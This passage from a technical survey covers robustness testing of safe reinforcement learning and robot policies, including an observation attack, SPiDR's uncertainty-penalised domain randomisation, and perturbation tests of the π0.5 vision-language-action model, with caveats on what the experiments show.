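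In *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022) exploited this weakness with an attack that chooses false observations to raise the agent's reward. The attack causes unsafe behaviour and is hard to notice because the reward stays high.

Gu and colleagues tested two safe reinforcement learning methods, CRPO and PCRPO, on Walker2d, adding noise during training to either the agent's actions or the cost it observed. CRPO quickly got worse, while PCRPO did better with the noise than without it.

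Chen and colleagues compared safe and ordinary robust methods on a simulated arm that opens a drawer. An episode was successful if the drawer opened more than 30 cm, and safe if the total cost of pushing joints towards their limits stayed below 20. The 14 test conditions lay outside the training ranges, with changes such as doubling the drawer's damping or delaying commands by 67 ms. They ran each method with three seeds and 128 episodes per condition.

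| Method | Drawer opened | Within the joint-limit budget |
|---|---|---|
| PPO with domain randomisation | 99.6% | 0% |
| SPiDR with PPO | 99.6% | 84% |

SPiDR also randomises the simulator, but it adds a penalty to the cost when the randomised simulators predict different next states. The agent therefore keeps a larger safety margin where the dynamics are uncertain. *SPiDR* (2025) reports that the method kept two real robots within their safety limits without further training on the hardware.

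The randomised PPO agent trained without a cost limit, so training gave it no incentive to protect its joints. The result shows that an agent can have a high success rate and still behave unsafely, but not that SPiDR's uncertainty penalty caused the difference between the agents. Showing that would require a comparison with PPO trained under the same cost limit but without robust training.

High returns were also misleading on a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid. With action delays of 20 to 80 ms, the two policies with the highest returns stayed upright for the full 20 seconds in only about a quarter of episodes.

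### A vision-language-action policy

RobustRLlib also includes a test of π0.5, a vision-language-action model. Chen and colleagues trained it on demonstrations of a two-armed robot inserting a battery into a computer mouse, then applied eight kinds of perturbation in a simulator. At the strongest levels tested, the model kept 95% of its unperturbed performance under changed gravity but only 33% under image blur.

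The blur changed the images by only 13%. Changes in brightness altered them about seven times as much but had almost no effect on performance. A perturbation budget based on pixel values would therefore wrongly rank brightness changes as more harmful than blur. Blur may do more damage because it hides the edges and small parts that the robot needs to locate.

The real robot had a measured delay of 83 ms and command noise of 0.020 radians. Both corresponded to the second of the four levels, so the harsher levels exceeded what the hardware normally produces.

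The performance score measures how closely the policy's joint movements follow a recorded demonstration, not whether the battery ends up in the mouse. A policy that recovered from a disturbance by taking a different path could lose points even if it completed the task. Chen and colleagues tested only one policy, without a robustly trained version for comparison, so the experiment identifies the policy's weaknesses but does not show whether robust training would fix them.
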